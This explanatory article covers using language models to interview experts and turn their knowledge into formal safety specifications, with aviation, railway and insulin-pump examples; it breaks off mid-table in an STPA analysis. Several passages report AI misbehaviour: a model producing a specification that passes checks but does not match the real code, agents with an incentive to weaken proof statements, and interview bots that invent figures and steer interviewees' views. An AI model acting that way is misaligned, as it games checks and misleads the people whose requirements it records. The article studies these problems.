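# Using language models to capture safety specifications from stakeholders and domain experts

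## What a specification is and how it comes to be wrong

A safety specification is a statement of what a system must do and must never do, precise enough that someone can check the system against it. Engineers write them for aircraft controllers, railway signals and medical pumps, and researchers want them for artificial intelligence too. Much of what they need to know comes from people who seldom write formal logic, such as nurses who know which alarms the night shift ignores, pilots, plant operators and families who live downwind of a plant. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can interview these people, tidy up what they say and translate it into a form that a machine can check. They can also make mistakes at any of these stages. Errors in the specification are hard to find because every later check uses the specification as its standard.

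A stakeholder is anyone who uses, runs, pays for, regulates or is affected by a system. A domain expert has working knowledge of the field in which the system will act, but usually no training in formal logic. Elicitation is the engineering term for drawing out what these people want and know. Some of what experts know is tacit, meaning they rely on it every day but have never put it into words.

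### Requirement, specification and implementation

A requirement describes what people want to be true in the world once the system is running. A specification describes how the system must behave. The implementation is the program or machine. At a railway level crossing, the requirement might be that a train and a car are never on the crossing at the same moment. The specification might be that when the track sensor reports a train, the controller lowers the barrier within ten seconds and keeps it down until a second sensor reports that the train has cleared. The implementation is the controller's code.

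Verification checks the implementation against the specification. Software can do much of this, and can sometimes prove mathematically that the implementation meets the specification. Validation checks whether the specification expresses what people meant. Software can only help with this, because the specification must be compared with what those people had in mind.

In the 1990s the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave set out how requirement and specification fit together. Their relation is short:

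W, S ⊢ R

W stands for assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement; the sign ⊢ means that the left side implies the right side. The specification alone almost never implies the requirement. At the crossing, W has to include at least these assumptions: a train takes thirty seconds or more to get from the sensor to the crossing, a car already on the tracks needs less than twenty seconds to get off, drivers do not steer around a lowered barrier, and the sensors work. Together, W and S then imply R, because the barrier is down by second ten, the last car is off by second thirty, and the train arrives no earlier than that. If the railway introduces a train that covers the distance in fifteen seconds, that train can hit a car even though the controller still meets its specification.

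The practical value of the relation is that it tells an engineer where to look. If the code departs from S, verification can find the fault. If S is too weak to deliver R even when all the assumptions hold, a careful reader or a theorem prover can find that too, provided somebody has written all of it down. But if an assumption in W is false, no amount of work on the code or the logic will reveal it. It takes someone who knows the crossing, and who knows for instance that farm trailers get stuck there in winter. (Contradictory assumptions are a separate trap, since they imply any requirement at all and leave a specification that is verified but empty.)

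### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an earth embankment. The co-pilot and one passenger died. The accident has become a standard example of a rule that worked as written but failed in practice.

The rule was sensible because ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wing to destroy its lift) and reverse thrust both slow an aircraft on the runway but can be catastrophic in the air. In 1991 a thrust reverser opened during the climb and brought down a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board. The A320's software therefore had to confirm that the aircraft was on the ground before allowing either to operate. According to the Polish investigators' accident report, the spoilers required a load of about 6.3 tonnes on each of the two main landing-gear legs,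 or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required the load on both legs. The pilots could not override these conditions.

The crew had a warning of wind shear and expected a crosswind, so they came in fast and banked slightly to the right. By the time they landed, the wind had become a tailwind. The right gear touched down about 770 metres past the start of a 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear followed about nine seconds later, at about 1,525 metres. The wheels slid on a film of water instead of spinning up. During those nine seconds, the software's test classed the aircraft as still in the air even though it was already moving along the runway.

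In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement (R) was that the braking devices work on the ground and only there. The specification (S) was the test of weight and wheel speed. The assumptions about the world (W) included that an aircraft on the ground has its weight on both legs or its wheels turning fast. That assumption was false for a banked landing on a flooded runway. The software met its specification throughout, so no test of the program against its specification could have exposed this problem. The investigators listed the crew's decisions first among the causes and the aircraft's design features after them, so the rule does not explain the whole accident.

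### Traces and the four temporal operators

A machine usually checks a rule against a trace, a step-by-step record of a system's states. A specification divides all possible traces into those it allows and those it forbids. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford University and NASA's Ames Research Center, uses linear temporal logic (LTL) to express specifications. LTL adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Four of these time operators are used most often.

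| Operator | Symbol | When it holds | Example at the level crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G | The statement is true now and at every later step | Whenever the barrier is down, the warning lights are on |
| eventually | F | The statement is true now or at some later step | The barrier goes up again |
| next | X | The statement is true at the following step | After the sensor reports a train, the lights are on one step later |
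| until | U | One statement stays true up to the step at which another becomes true, and that step does come | The barrier stays down until the train has cleared |

The following five-step trace satisfies all four examples. At step 1 there is no train, the lights are off and the barrier is up. At step 2 the sensor reports a train. At step 3 the lights come on, and at step 4 the barrier is down. At step 5 the train has cleared, the barrier is up and the lights are off. If instead the barrier drops at step 3 and the lights come on only at step 4, the trace breaks the "next" rule. It also breaks the "always" rule, because step 3 has a lowered barrier and no lights.

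The word "eventually" deserves some suspicion in a safety specification because it sets no time limit. A rule that a barrier must eventually go up is satisfied even if the barrier takes a week to go up. No finite recording can refute such a rule, since the event may happen after the recording ends, whereas a single bad step refutes an "always" rule. Adding a deadline, such as "within 30 steps", limits the delay and allows a finite recording to show a violation.

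### An autopilot rule and five ways to get it wrong

Mendoza and colleagues take one of their examples from LMCPS, a collection of aerospace requirements. In plain words, it requires the autopilot to pull the aircraft up when the aircraft exceeds its sensor limits, provided that the pilot is not in control and that the system is supported and free of failures. It is an ordinary requirement, with a trigger, a response and several conditions. The original wording is that exceeding the limits shall "latch" the pull-up, which doesn't specify when the command begins or how long it lasts.

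A mis-captured requirement is a written requirement that differs from what the stakeholder meant. Five things can go wrong with it.

The simplest error is omission. Mendoza and colleagues show an attempt to split the autopilot sentence into parts that leaves out the whole clause about the pilot and the failures. The remaining rule requires the autopilot to pull up whenever the aircraft exceeds its limits, even when the pilot has the controls and is diving on purpose. A missing phrase can therefore make a rule stricter, because without the condition the system acts more often than anyone wanted.

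Invention is the opposite fault, where the written version contains something nobody asked for. A model trained on many aviation documents might add a plausible-looking requirement that the pull-up begin within two seconds. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a real case from software. The team behind the SysMoBench benchmark asked Claude to specify how the program Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that lets several computers keep one shared record. Claude returned essentially the specification printed in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check, even though it had little to do with Etcd.

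A specification can keep all the words of a requirement and still get its meaning wrong. For example, "exceeding sensor limits" may refer to the moment the aircraft first crosses a limit, or to every step it spends beyond one. If the aircraft stays outside its limits for ten steps, the rule requires one pull-up command on the first reading and ten on the second. Both readings are valid English, and only someone who knows what the autopilot is for can choose between them.

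A weakened specification covers the same subject as the intended requirement but demands less. If the engineer wanted the autopilot to pull up at the very next step, but the formula only requires it to do so "eventually", then a trace in which it pulls up ten minutes later, too late to help, counts as correct. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI agent rewarded in training for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

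The remaining fault is a false assumption about the environment. The autopilot rule assumes that the failure flag is reliable. If an iced-up sensor keeps reporting a normal value and nothing raises the flag, the autopilot may follow the rule and fly into the ground. Unlike the other four faults, this one may occur even when the text matches the stakeholder's words exactly, because the stakeholder holds the same false belief. Comparing the written rule with the original sentence will reveal most omissions and inventions, and showing people concrete traces helps with wrong readings and weakened demands. Neither method would have caught the Warsaw assumption unless somebody had thought to ask about crosswinds and standing water.

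### Why more now depends on the specification

People have always written bad specifications, but the steps that come after writing one now take less effort. Machine-checked proof used to take so much work that few projects attempted it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code and a proof that the code does exactly what its specification says. Tolmach and Klaus note that it took years of expert work.

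LLMs are unusually well suited to writing the proofs in such projects. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it does not matter if the model hallucinates, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so there is almost no chance of it accepting a bad proof. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with such a proof than handwritten code.

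No similar check protects the specification. No checker can reject a formula because it differs from what a nurse meant, so a proof can be valid and still establish the wrong property. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling because proofs have become easier to produce. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their example is hard to dispute. Before anyone can prove a queue shared by several processes "correct", someone must decide whether that means that it never corrupts memory, that it never locks up, or that items leave in the order in which they arrived. They must also decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory.

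The figures they cite support this. In SysMoBench, specifications by leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but around 46% on conformance to the actual code. In another study, an agent wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics, of which 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Code and mathematics have fairly definite right answers, and there is no obvious reason to expect a smaller gap when the original is a remark by a ward manager.

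The clearest demonstration of how easy proof has become dates from October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, in which a program runs a library on generated inputs and watches for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, at 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check that a programmer has placed in the code). The result covers every input under 64 megabytes, whereas fuzzing covers only the inputs it tries. It holds within a mathematical model of the processor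 and of the Linux operating system. That model is W again, and the theorem does not apply to a real machine that departs from it.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a project that automatically converted existing fuzz tests into specifications for software libraries, apparently without having to ask stakeholders what the libraries should do. Claude then supplied about 180 million lines of proofs, and in the process found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The conversion could work without interviews because practically everyone wants a library not to crash, and because the programmers had already written down their assertions. The same project proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to RFC 1950, the published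 standard in which people had long before written down what the software should do.

Most safety requirements demand more than the absence of crashes. A library that returns the wrong answer to every query can satisfy a no-crash theorem, and so can a drug pump that delivers ten times the prescribed dose. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies faults like these, in which software violates implicit rules about how it should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using LLMs to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. A model can thus infer some unwritten rules from the code it reads. The software's owners still have to confirm whether an inferred rule is the one they wanted, and for a hospital or a power station, much of the relevant rule is nowhere in the code.

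### The safety specification in Guaranteed Safe AI

In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose the most ambitious plan for using safety specifications. They argue that testing alone cannot give high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss serious failures. A Guaranteed Safe AI system would instead carry a quantitative guarantee, built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. At best this guarantee is a proof, and otherwise it could be, for example, an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

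The framework includes a world model because people care about outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only establish that certain inputs lead to certain outputs, and whether an output harms someone depends on what happens next. With one, a safety specification can rule out outcomes as well as behaviours, or limit their probability. The framework closely resembles Jackson and Zave's relation. The world model corresponds to W, and the verified behaviour of the AI corresponds to S. The safety specification is a formal version of R when it is stated in terms of harm to people rather than signals on a wire.

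The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, that bound is about 90% over a thousand steps and about 37% over ten thousand. To the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough, they reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model makes explicit. The second reply is fair, but explicit beliefs can still be wrong, as the Warsaw rule was despite its exact thresholds in tonnes and knots.

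They propose a scale for the specification itself, from Level 0, no specification, to Level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. At Level 2, the specification is in ordinary language and an opaque AI system interprets it. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, which are routine in the design of automatic controllers. Level 5 consists of parts that an AI has drafted and humans have audited, and most resembles the use of language models to turn expert knowledge into formal rules. Specifications are harder to write for more open-ended settings. A rule that keeps a robot from colliding with things is manageable, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a detailed model of the world to predict what the advice will lead to, and reasonable people disagree about borderline cases of "harm".

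The definition of a Guaranteed Safe system also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk. Dalrymple and colleagues add that collective deliberation should ideally determine these criteria. A verifier can test a system against a limit of one death in a million hours of operation, but it cannot determine whether the limit should have been one in ten million, or whether the people exposed to the risk would have counted injuries as well.

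## Interviewing stakeholders and experts with a language model

At the start of a project, stakeholders have usually not written down which risks they would accept or which harms they want to prevent. The interviewer therefore cannot ask them which of two readings of a written requirement is right, and has to ask open-ended questions about what happens when things go wrong and what must never happen.

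Experts are difficult to interview because they may become less aware of their own thinking as they become more skilled. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) point this out in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, and add that people can only report what is in their conscious attention at the time. A signaller asked about the rules of a level crossing will probably recite the rulebook and mention only later, if at all, that farm trailers get stuck there in winter.

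Li and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, made an early case for letting the model ask the questions. A person who wants a model to follow their preferences can write a prompt, which relies on them to think of everything, or label examples that an algorithm picks (active learning). Li and colleagues proposed a third method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which the model asks the person free-form questions, infers their preferences from the answers and applies those preferences to decisions. They argued that this captures nuances that prompts miss, because people don't fully know what they want. Their aim was personalisation, where a wrong guess usually does little harm. Later researchers have used the same idea to build agents that interview people about software requirements.

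### The interview loop

An interviewing agent is a language model inside a program that runs in a loop. In each round, the program gives the model context, the model generates a question, the program records the interviewee's answer, and either the program or the model determines what to ask next or whether to stop.

The instructions can be very short. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes a chatbot of the same name, one version of which ran on three sentences of instructions. These told GPT-4o to act as an interviewer, "bombard" the stakeholder with questions, and ask one at a time, or two if both concerned the same topic. With earlier drafts, the chatbot had behaved like an assistant and waited for the user to lead. A longer version added a five-step guide to interviewing, with advice such as having customers walk through a scenario step by step.

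*SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) gives the interviewing model a guide with 10 topics and 48 subtopics. A second model keeps notes under each subtopic and marks the ones that the interviewee has covered. For a subtopic to count as covered, the answer should describe a situation, a task, an action and a result. "We check the pumps regularly" would not meet this standard, so the interviewer would have a reason to ask about the last check.

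To decide what to ask next, SparkMe uses a score for the whole interview:

U = αC − βL + γE

C measures how many of the planned subtopics the answers cover in enough depth. L is the burden on the interviewee, which grows with the number of questions. E measures emergent subtopics, which are relevant topics that the interviewee raises but the guide doesn't include. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. After every second question, a planning model simulates three ways the conversation might continue over the next three questions, estimates how much each would add to U, and passes the best one to the interviewer.

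In the scoring that Anugraha and colleagues used for their evaluation, a new theme is worth twice as much as a planned subtopic, and each question beyond the first ten subtracts two-thirds of a subtopic's value. A follow-up that adds only a minor detail therefore lowers the score. That may suit a survey of office workers, but a minor detail can be the exception that a safety specification needs, so a safety engineer would probably want a lower penalty per question (β) and a higher weight on new themes (γ).

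In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead use a checklist to steer OntoAgent, an agent that conducts interviews about new websites. The checklist is organized as a tree. Experts supply the top level (interaction, content and style), and a model reads sample project descriptions and fills in the branches, such as "search", and the details under each branch, such as sorting rules. During the interview, the program picks a detail from the tree and the model writes a question about it. Jin and colleagues added the agent's parts one at a time and measured how many unstated requirements it drew out of a simulated customer.

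| Version | What the new part does | Unstated requirements found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | The model asks whatever it likes | 13% |
| With the checklist tree | The model asks about details in the tree | 41% |
| With a first ranking | The interview starts with the branches closest to the customer's request | 58% |
| With re-ranking | The program reorders the remaining details as answers come in | 64% |
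| With pruning | The program drops branches that the customer has rejected | 69% |

Pruning is the main worry in safety work because it can miss exceptions that an expert has forgotten. After several fruitless questions in one area, OntoAgent asks whether the customer has any other requirements there, and it drops the whole area if the answer is "no".

The agent should also read answers back to the interviewee. In LLMREI, the longer prompt asked for a closing summary and produced one more reliably than the shorter prompt. But Korn and colleagues noticed that when interviewees seemed short of time or interest, both versions ended the interview quickly and could skip the summary. Busy people, including most clinicians, would then have the least chance to correct errors in their recorded answers.

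In an invented example, an agent interviews an intensive-care nurse about a pump that feeds drugs into a vein. The nurse starts with a rule: "If there's air in the line, the pump has to stop straight away." The agent asks, "When did that alarm last go off, and what did you do first?" It asks about a real event because someone who has no exceptions in mind will honestly say there are none. The nurse remembers a night the week before. "I got the spare pump running. He was on noradrenaline, that's what was holding his blood pressure up. You can't just let that stop." The agent reads this back. "So air in the line normally means the pump should stop, but with noradrenaline the stop is dangerous too. Have I got that right, and does it apply to other drugs?" The nurse mentions adrenaline and says the pharmacist keeps a list.

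The nurse had acted on the exception a week earlier but did not recall it when asked a general question about air in the line. The agent should now record the rule, the exception in the nurse's own words, and the open question of what the pump should do when the air and stopping the pump could each kill the patient. A careless agent would answer that question for the nurse, perhaps by requiring the pump to sound an alarm and keep running for another 60 seconds.

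### How much interviewing agents find out

Korn and colleagues tested LLMREI in 33 interviews. The interviewees, mostly computer science students, played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort from a written briefing. The researchers checked the results against a list of 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resort. With the short prompt, the bot drew out 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% in part. Raters found about as many interviewing mistakes as in earlier interviews by trained students. These results are decent, but they are weak evidence that the bot can draw out tacit knowledge, because the briefing had already put the requirements into words.

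*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier, harder test from the same team as OntoAgent. It cut each of 101 website descriptions down to a vague first request and counted only the missing details that an interviewing model recovered from a simulated customer. DeepSeek V3.2 did best of the seven models, recovering 32%. GPT-5.2 recovered 13% even though it nearly always used all 20 of its turns, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six and recovered 8%. When the models reasoned step by step before each question, their useful questions came earlier, but the total did not reliably rise. The models hardly ever found out what customers wanted the site to look like.

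Stronger models have come out since, so the exact scores are probably out of date. The comparison with OntoAgent is more informative, because GPT-5.1 went from 13% to 69% with no change to the model. It seems to have been limited more by the lack of a plan than by a lack of ability. Part of the gain, though, comes from websites being similar. The checklist came from other projects in the same collection as the test cases. An engineer who wanted a checklist for a chemical plant would need records of similar plants, and even then it would not include a hazard unique to that plant.

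Six people also tried OntoAgent while playing stakeholders, and rated its effectiveness at 5.9 out of 7, against 5.1 for the best alternative. Such ratings can support claims about clarity and comfort but cannot show that the answers were deep, complete or accurate, a limitation that *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) states for its own questionnaire.

Trials with people speaking for themselves are rarer. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a text interview with either a person or a small AI model about asking for help with their studies. In the 41 interviews they analysed, the AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time and collected roughly 65% more text. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale and found no difference, but the sample was too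 small to rule out a difference of up to three-quarters of a point. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. The researchers also had to discard the first day's four AI interviews because the system repeated itself and, in one case, produced long passages unrelated to the interview.

In the largest of these trials with people, Anugraha and colleagues recruited 70 workers from seven professions and had SparkMe interview half of them and MimiTalk, the strongest competitor in their simulations, interview the other half. Participants and others in the same occupations rated SparkMe's interviews as better and more adaptive, and confirmed insights specific to their professions that MimiTalk had not brought out. The interviews were about how people use AI at work, which most people can talk about freely, and did not require anyone to recall a near-accident.

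An interview can produce more text without going deeper. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI voice model interview 15 students about their use of AI, and coded all 428 of its turns. Only 4.9% of the turns asked for an example or more detail about something the student had said. Another 27% were bare acknowledgements such as "wow, that's interesting". Although the model was instructed to ask one question at a time, 29% of the turns that contained a question contained two or more, and students often answered only the first. In a safety interview, people might skip a question about what happens when the power fails.

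Five of the same 15 students, however, felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them, which is a reason to keep trying these interviews. A nurse might tell a bot, but not a manager, that the night shift silences a certain alarm. But one student admitted to feeling no need to go deeper into the answers. Both effects could come from the absence of a listener whose opinion matters.

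### The Hannover study

A model can also help after a stakeholder has written a first draft. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, January 2026) reports a study of this from Leibniz University Hannover. Each of 26 software students and professionals wrote five requirements for a new programming environment (the application in which programmers write and test code), using the form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". A moderator prompted GPT-4o with these and the participant's age, education and experience, and the model rewrote the requirements. The participants then compared the 130 revisions with their originals.

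The participants preferred the revisions on all four scales: alignment with what they had meant, readability, clarity of the reasons, and freedom from ambiguity. The typical participant's median rating was "better" on each scale, and nobody's median fell below "equal". In 43% of cases, participants said that the revision included something important that they had left out, and in 35% they said that it helped them understand their own requirement. They judged that 7 of the 130 revisions (5%) contained a factual or logical error.

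The ten experienced participants judged 50 revisions and found six of those seven errors, a rate of 12%. The 16 less experienced participants judged 80 revisions and found one. If GPT-4o made errors equally often for both groups, the less experienced group missed eight or nine. Alternatively, the experienced participants may have written more specialised requirements, which were easier for GPT-4o to distort. Seven errors are too few to tell which explanation is right. If the first is, projects that rely on lay stakeholders to catch a model's mistakes may miss many of them.

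Mircea and colleagues had participants judge the revisions because only the person who wrote a requirement knows what they meant. That is a fair argument, but self-rated alignment is weak evidence of accuracy. Participants gave their ratings after reading a fluent version of a thought that may have been vague to begin with. People have trouble telling "that's what I meant" from "that's a good idea," so the 43% could include both. Reviewers also tend to approve too much in general. The participants knew that an AI had written the revisions, and they had no human editor's version to compare them with.

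Researchers could run a stricter test by planting errors in some of the revisions and counting how many the authors catch. They could also ask the authors to decide a few concrete cases before seeing the revision ("should the program save your file here or not?"), then check the revised text against those decisions. Neither method would catch a false assumption like the one in Warsaw. Mircea and colleagues warn that patients or elderly users may respond differently from people who write software.

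### Simulated stakeholders

Interviews take up experts' time, so developers sometimes have a language model play the expert as well as the interviewer. They do this to test interviewing agents, and some have tried using the simulated expert's answers as a source of requirements.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, gave their information up front and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course where people would push back. On a 0 to 100 scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.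 Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, worked with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A team that replaces interviews with simulations could therefore misjudge some groups of stakeholders more than others.

ReqElicitGym takes precautions against this. Its simulated customer reveals a detail only when a question touches on it, and the paper compares the customer's behaviour with that of interviewees in 33 recorded dialogues. The simulated customer revealed details too early in 8% of cases and wrongly withheld them in 13%. The dialogues were about the same salon and ski resort as LLMREI's and are apparently the same interviews, which would mean the simulated customer was compared with students playing a role.

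Tacit knowledge is even harder to simulate, because someone has to write it down first. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes an agent that questioned simulated employees of invented companies and recovered 94.9% of the database table descriptions that the researchers had scattered among them. This is a good result for collecting scattered knowledge, but the simulated employees had no knowledge they couldn't put into words.

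Resendez, Hornback and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware LLMs for Healthcare Requirements Engineering*, tested whether a model can write requirements without interviews. They had a list of 366 requirements for a European system for sharing health and genetic data securely, compiled over 18 months from published literature and from surveys, workshops and focus groups with about 60 people. They asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to write requirements for the same system. The models got either no background documents, a summary of the project proposal, or scientific literature, and they played a paediatrician, a geneticist or no specific role. Running each of the 27 combinations 50 times produced 1,350 lists.

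Depending on the combination, between 0.6% and 5.3% of a model's requirements closely matched one on the experts' list. Gemini had the highest percentage, with roughly one match per list of about 22 requirements. Asking a model to play an expert made little difference. Providing documents did not improve the match either, although it made the lists much shorter. Without documents, the models wrote more than three times as many requirements as they did with the literature. Repeating the request would not help much, since the 50 lists from each combination were very similar in overall content.

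These percentages do not mean that 95% of the models' requirements were wrong. The researchers represented each requirement's meaning as a list of numbers and counted two requirements as a match if their similarity reached 0.70. A model that splits one expert requirement into four narrow ones could fail this test even if all four are sensible. The figures also don't show how many of the 366 expert requirements the models covered. It is more telling that documents and role prompts didn't help, because these are the obvious ways to make a model stand in for a specialist. Resendez and colleagues suggest that the workshops drew on priorities and tacit knowledge that the documents lacked, and that the models' lists could still help start a discussion with real experts.

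### When a suggestion becomes a requirement

A leading question contains the answer the interviewer expects. If the agent had asked the nurse, "Should the pump keep running when the drug is critical?", the nurse, if tired, might well have said yes, and the specification would have included a rule that nobody had thought through.

Interviewing agents often suggest ideas of their own. LLMREI asked whether the business owner would like appointment reminders, loyalty programmes or feedback collection. About 15% of its questions under the short prompt and 10% under the long one introduced new ideas like these, and Korn and colleagues found that the suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. One interviewee could not say how a customer should make a booking and asked for help, so the bot wrote out the process itself. It also invented facts. When another interviewee asked what the project would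 cost, the bot gave an estimate with no reliable basis.

Banning suggestions would be a mistake, because they also remind people of things. OntoAgent's checklist contains many "Do you need …?" questions, which may partly explain why it finds so much. But its main test could not have detected any harm from them, because the simulated customer has a fixed list of wants and confirms only what is on it. A real customer may first hear of a feature in such a question and come to believe they had always wanted it.

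An agent can also push people toward a view while agreeing with them. In the interviews by Zhang and colleagues, the bot praised a student's examples and then added that AI could speed up learning and improve accuracy, a position the student had not yet taken. In one of SparkMe's simulations, the agent suggested thinking of AI as a "stress test" for the interviewee's own reasoning, and the interviewee began its answer by calling it "a deliberate stress test". This interviewee was a language model playing someone who works in law, and a person might have been less compliant. It had also talked earlier about learning from the AI's mistakes, so the idea did not come entirely from the agent. However, someone reading only the notes could not tell that the agent had introduced the phrase.

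Language models may also influence what people care about. *Deflecting the Value Compass* describes a preregistered study in which 200 US adults reasoned about a decision, some of them in conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), these participants shifted towards a more personal focus than people who had only a non-interactive AI control, although the models' instructions mentioned no values. The shift had faded by the next task. Even a temporary shift can affect a specification, because the priorities that someone states during the interview stay in the document.

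Even without such influence, stated priorities are an imperfect guide to what people choose. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) analysed data on 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but their stated priorities revealed little about the concrete features they rewarded. Similarly, an expert who says that reliability matters most has not yet specified which failures are tolerable.

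The simplest remedy is to limit what the model may ask. Guven and colleagues fixed the main questions in advance and let the model write only the follow-ups, so that the researchers could justify every topic. A list of common interviewing mistakes also helps. In a study by Shen and colleagues, people rated GPT-4o's follow-up questions no worse than those of trained interviewers for relevance, clarity and informativeness, and rated them higher than the interviewers' when both were given a particular mistake to avoid. In the OntoAgent tests, an agent with prompts of this kind found 52% of the unstated requirements, against 39% for LLMREI's short prompt. These studies measured the quality of the questions and how much they uncovered, not whether people adopted fewer of the model's suggestions.

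The bot kept asking double questions despite its instructions, so Zhang and colleagues propose that the program check each question before the interviewee hears it. They also suggest that the agent praise people's effort and detail, but not their opinions. They did not test either idea, and the check would add delay, which had already left some students unsure whether the bot was still active. A simple addition would be to record who first mentioned each detail. If the agent was the first to mention the 60 seconds in the pump specification, an engineer would know to ask the nurse and the pharmacist again without mentioning the number.

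Another approach relies less on what experts say. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns from experts' decisions and puts the knowledge behind them into words. A model might have found the noradrenaline exception without an interview, using records of when nurses started the spare pump first. The nurses would still have to confirm the rule, since some habits are bad. The method also needs past decisions to learn from, and perhaps nobody on the ward has ever dealt with a pump that fails during a power cut.

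## Deriving safety requirements from an analysis of hazards

When asked what they want from a system, people mostly describe its purpose. Someone with diabetes wants an insulin pump to keep their blood sugar steady and need little attention. They probably won't add that the pump must not lose its record of earlier doses when they change the battery, because that has never happened to them. Many safety requirements concern failures like this, which few people have seen. An interview can reveal some of these requirements, as it did with the nurse and the noradrenaline, but only if the interviewee remembers or worries about something relevant.

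In a hazard analysis, analysts first decide which harms they want to prevent, then work out how the system could cause them and write a requirement against each possible cause. This usually takes expert workshops and several rounds of review, which become a bottleneck as systems grow more complex, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*. The institute sees promise in language models, but argues that just telling one to "list hazards" does not suit safety engineering, because the answers lack a consistent structure and are hard to trace.

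### STPA, worked through for an insulin pump

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts using older methods mostly look for parts that might break. With STPA, they also look for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact unsafely, as the landing gear and the braking software did in Warsaw. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and find the scenarios that could cause them. The analysts then derive requirements, including safety constraints, from the results.

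The following example is invented and much smaller than a real analysis. A patient wears an insulin pump, and a sensor under the skin measures glucose. When glucose is too high, a controller signals the pump to give a correction dose.

A loss occurs when stakeholders lose something they value, here the patient's life or health. Patients and clinicians, not a language model, should decide whether it also counts as a loss when a patient stops using the pump because its alarms wake them every night.

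A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. The pump's two obvious hazards are too much insulin in the patient's body, which lowers their blood sugar and can make them lose consciousness, and too little insulin for many hours, which can make their blood dangerously acidic.

The control structure is a diagram that shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. The patient tells the controller about meals, the controller commands the pump, and the sensor reports glucose to the controller a few minutes late. The patient also carries an insulin pen for emergencies. Any patient would know to include the pen, but a language model that has only the manufacturer's design documents might leave it out.

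An unsafe control action is a command, or a missing command, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The analysts check every command for four kinds of fault. For the correction dose, they might write:

| Fault | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | The controller gives no correction dose although glucose has been high for hours | Too little insulin |
| The command itself is unsafe | The controller gives a correction dose while an earlier dose is still working | Too much insulin |
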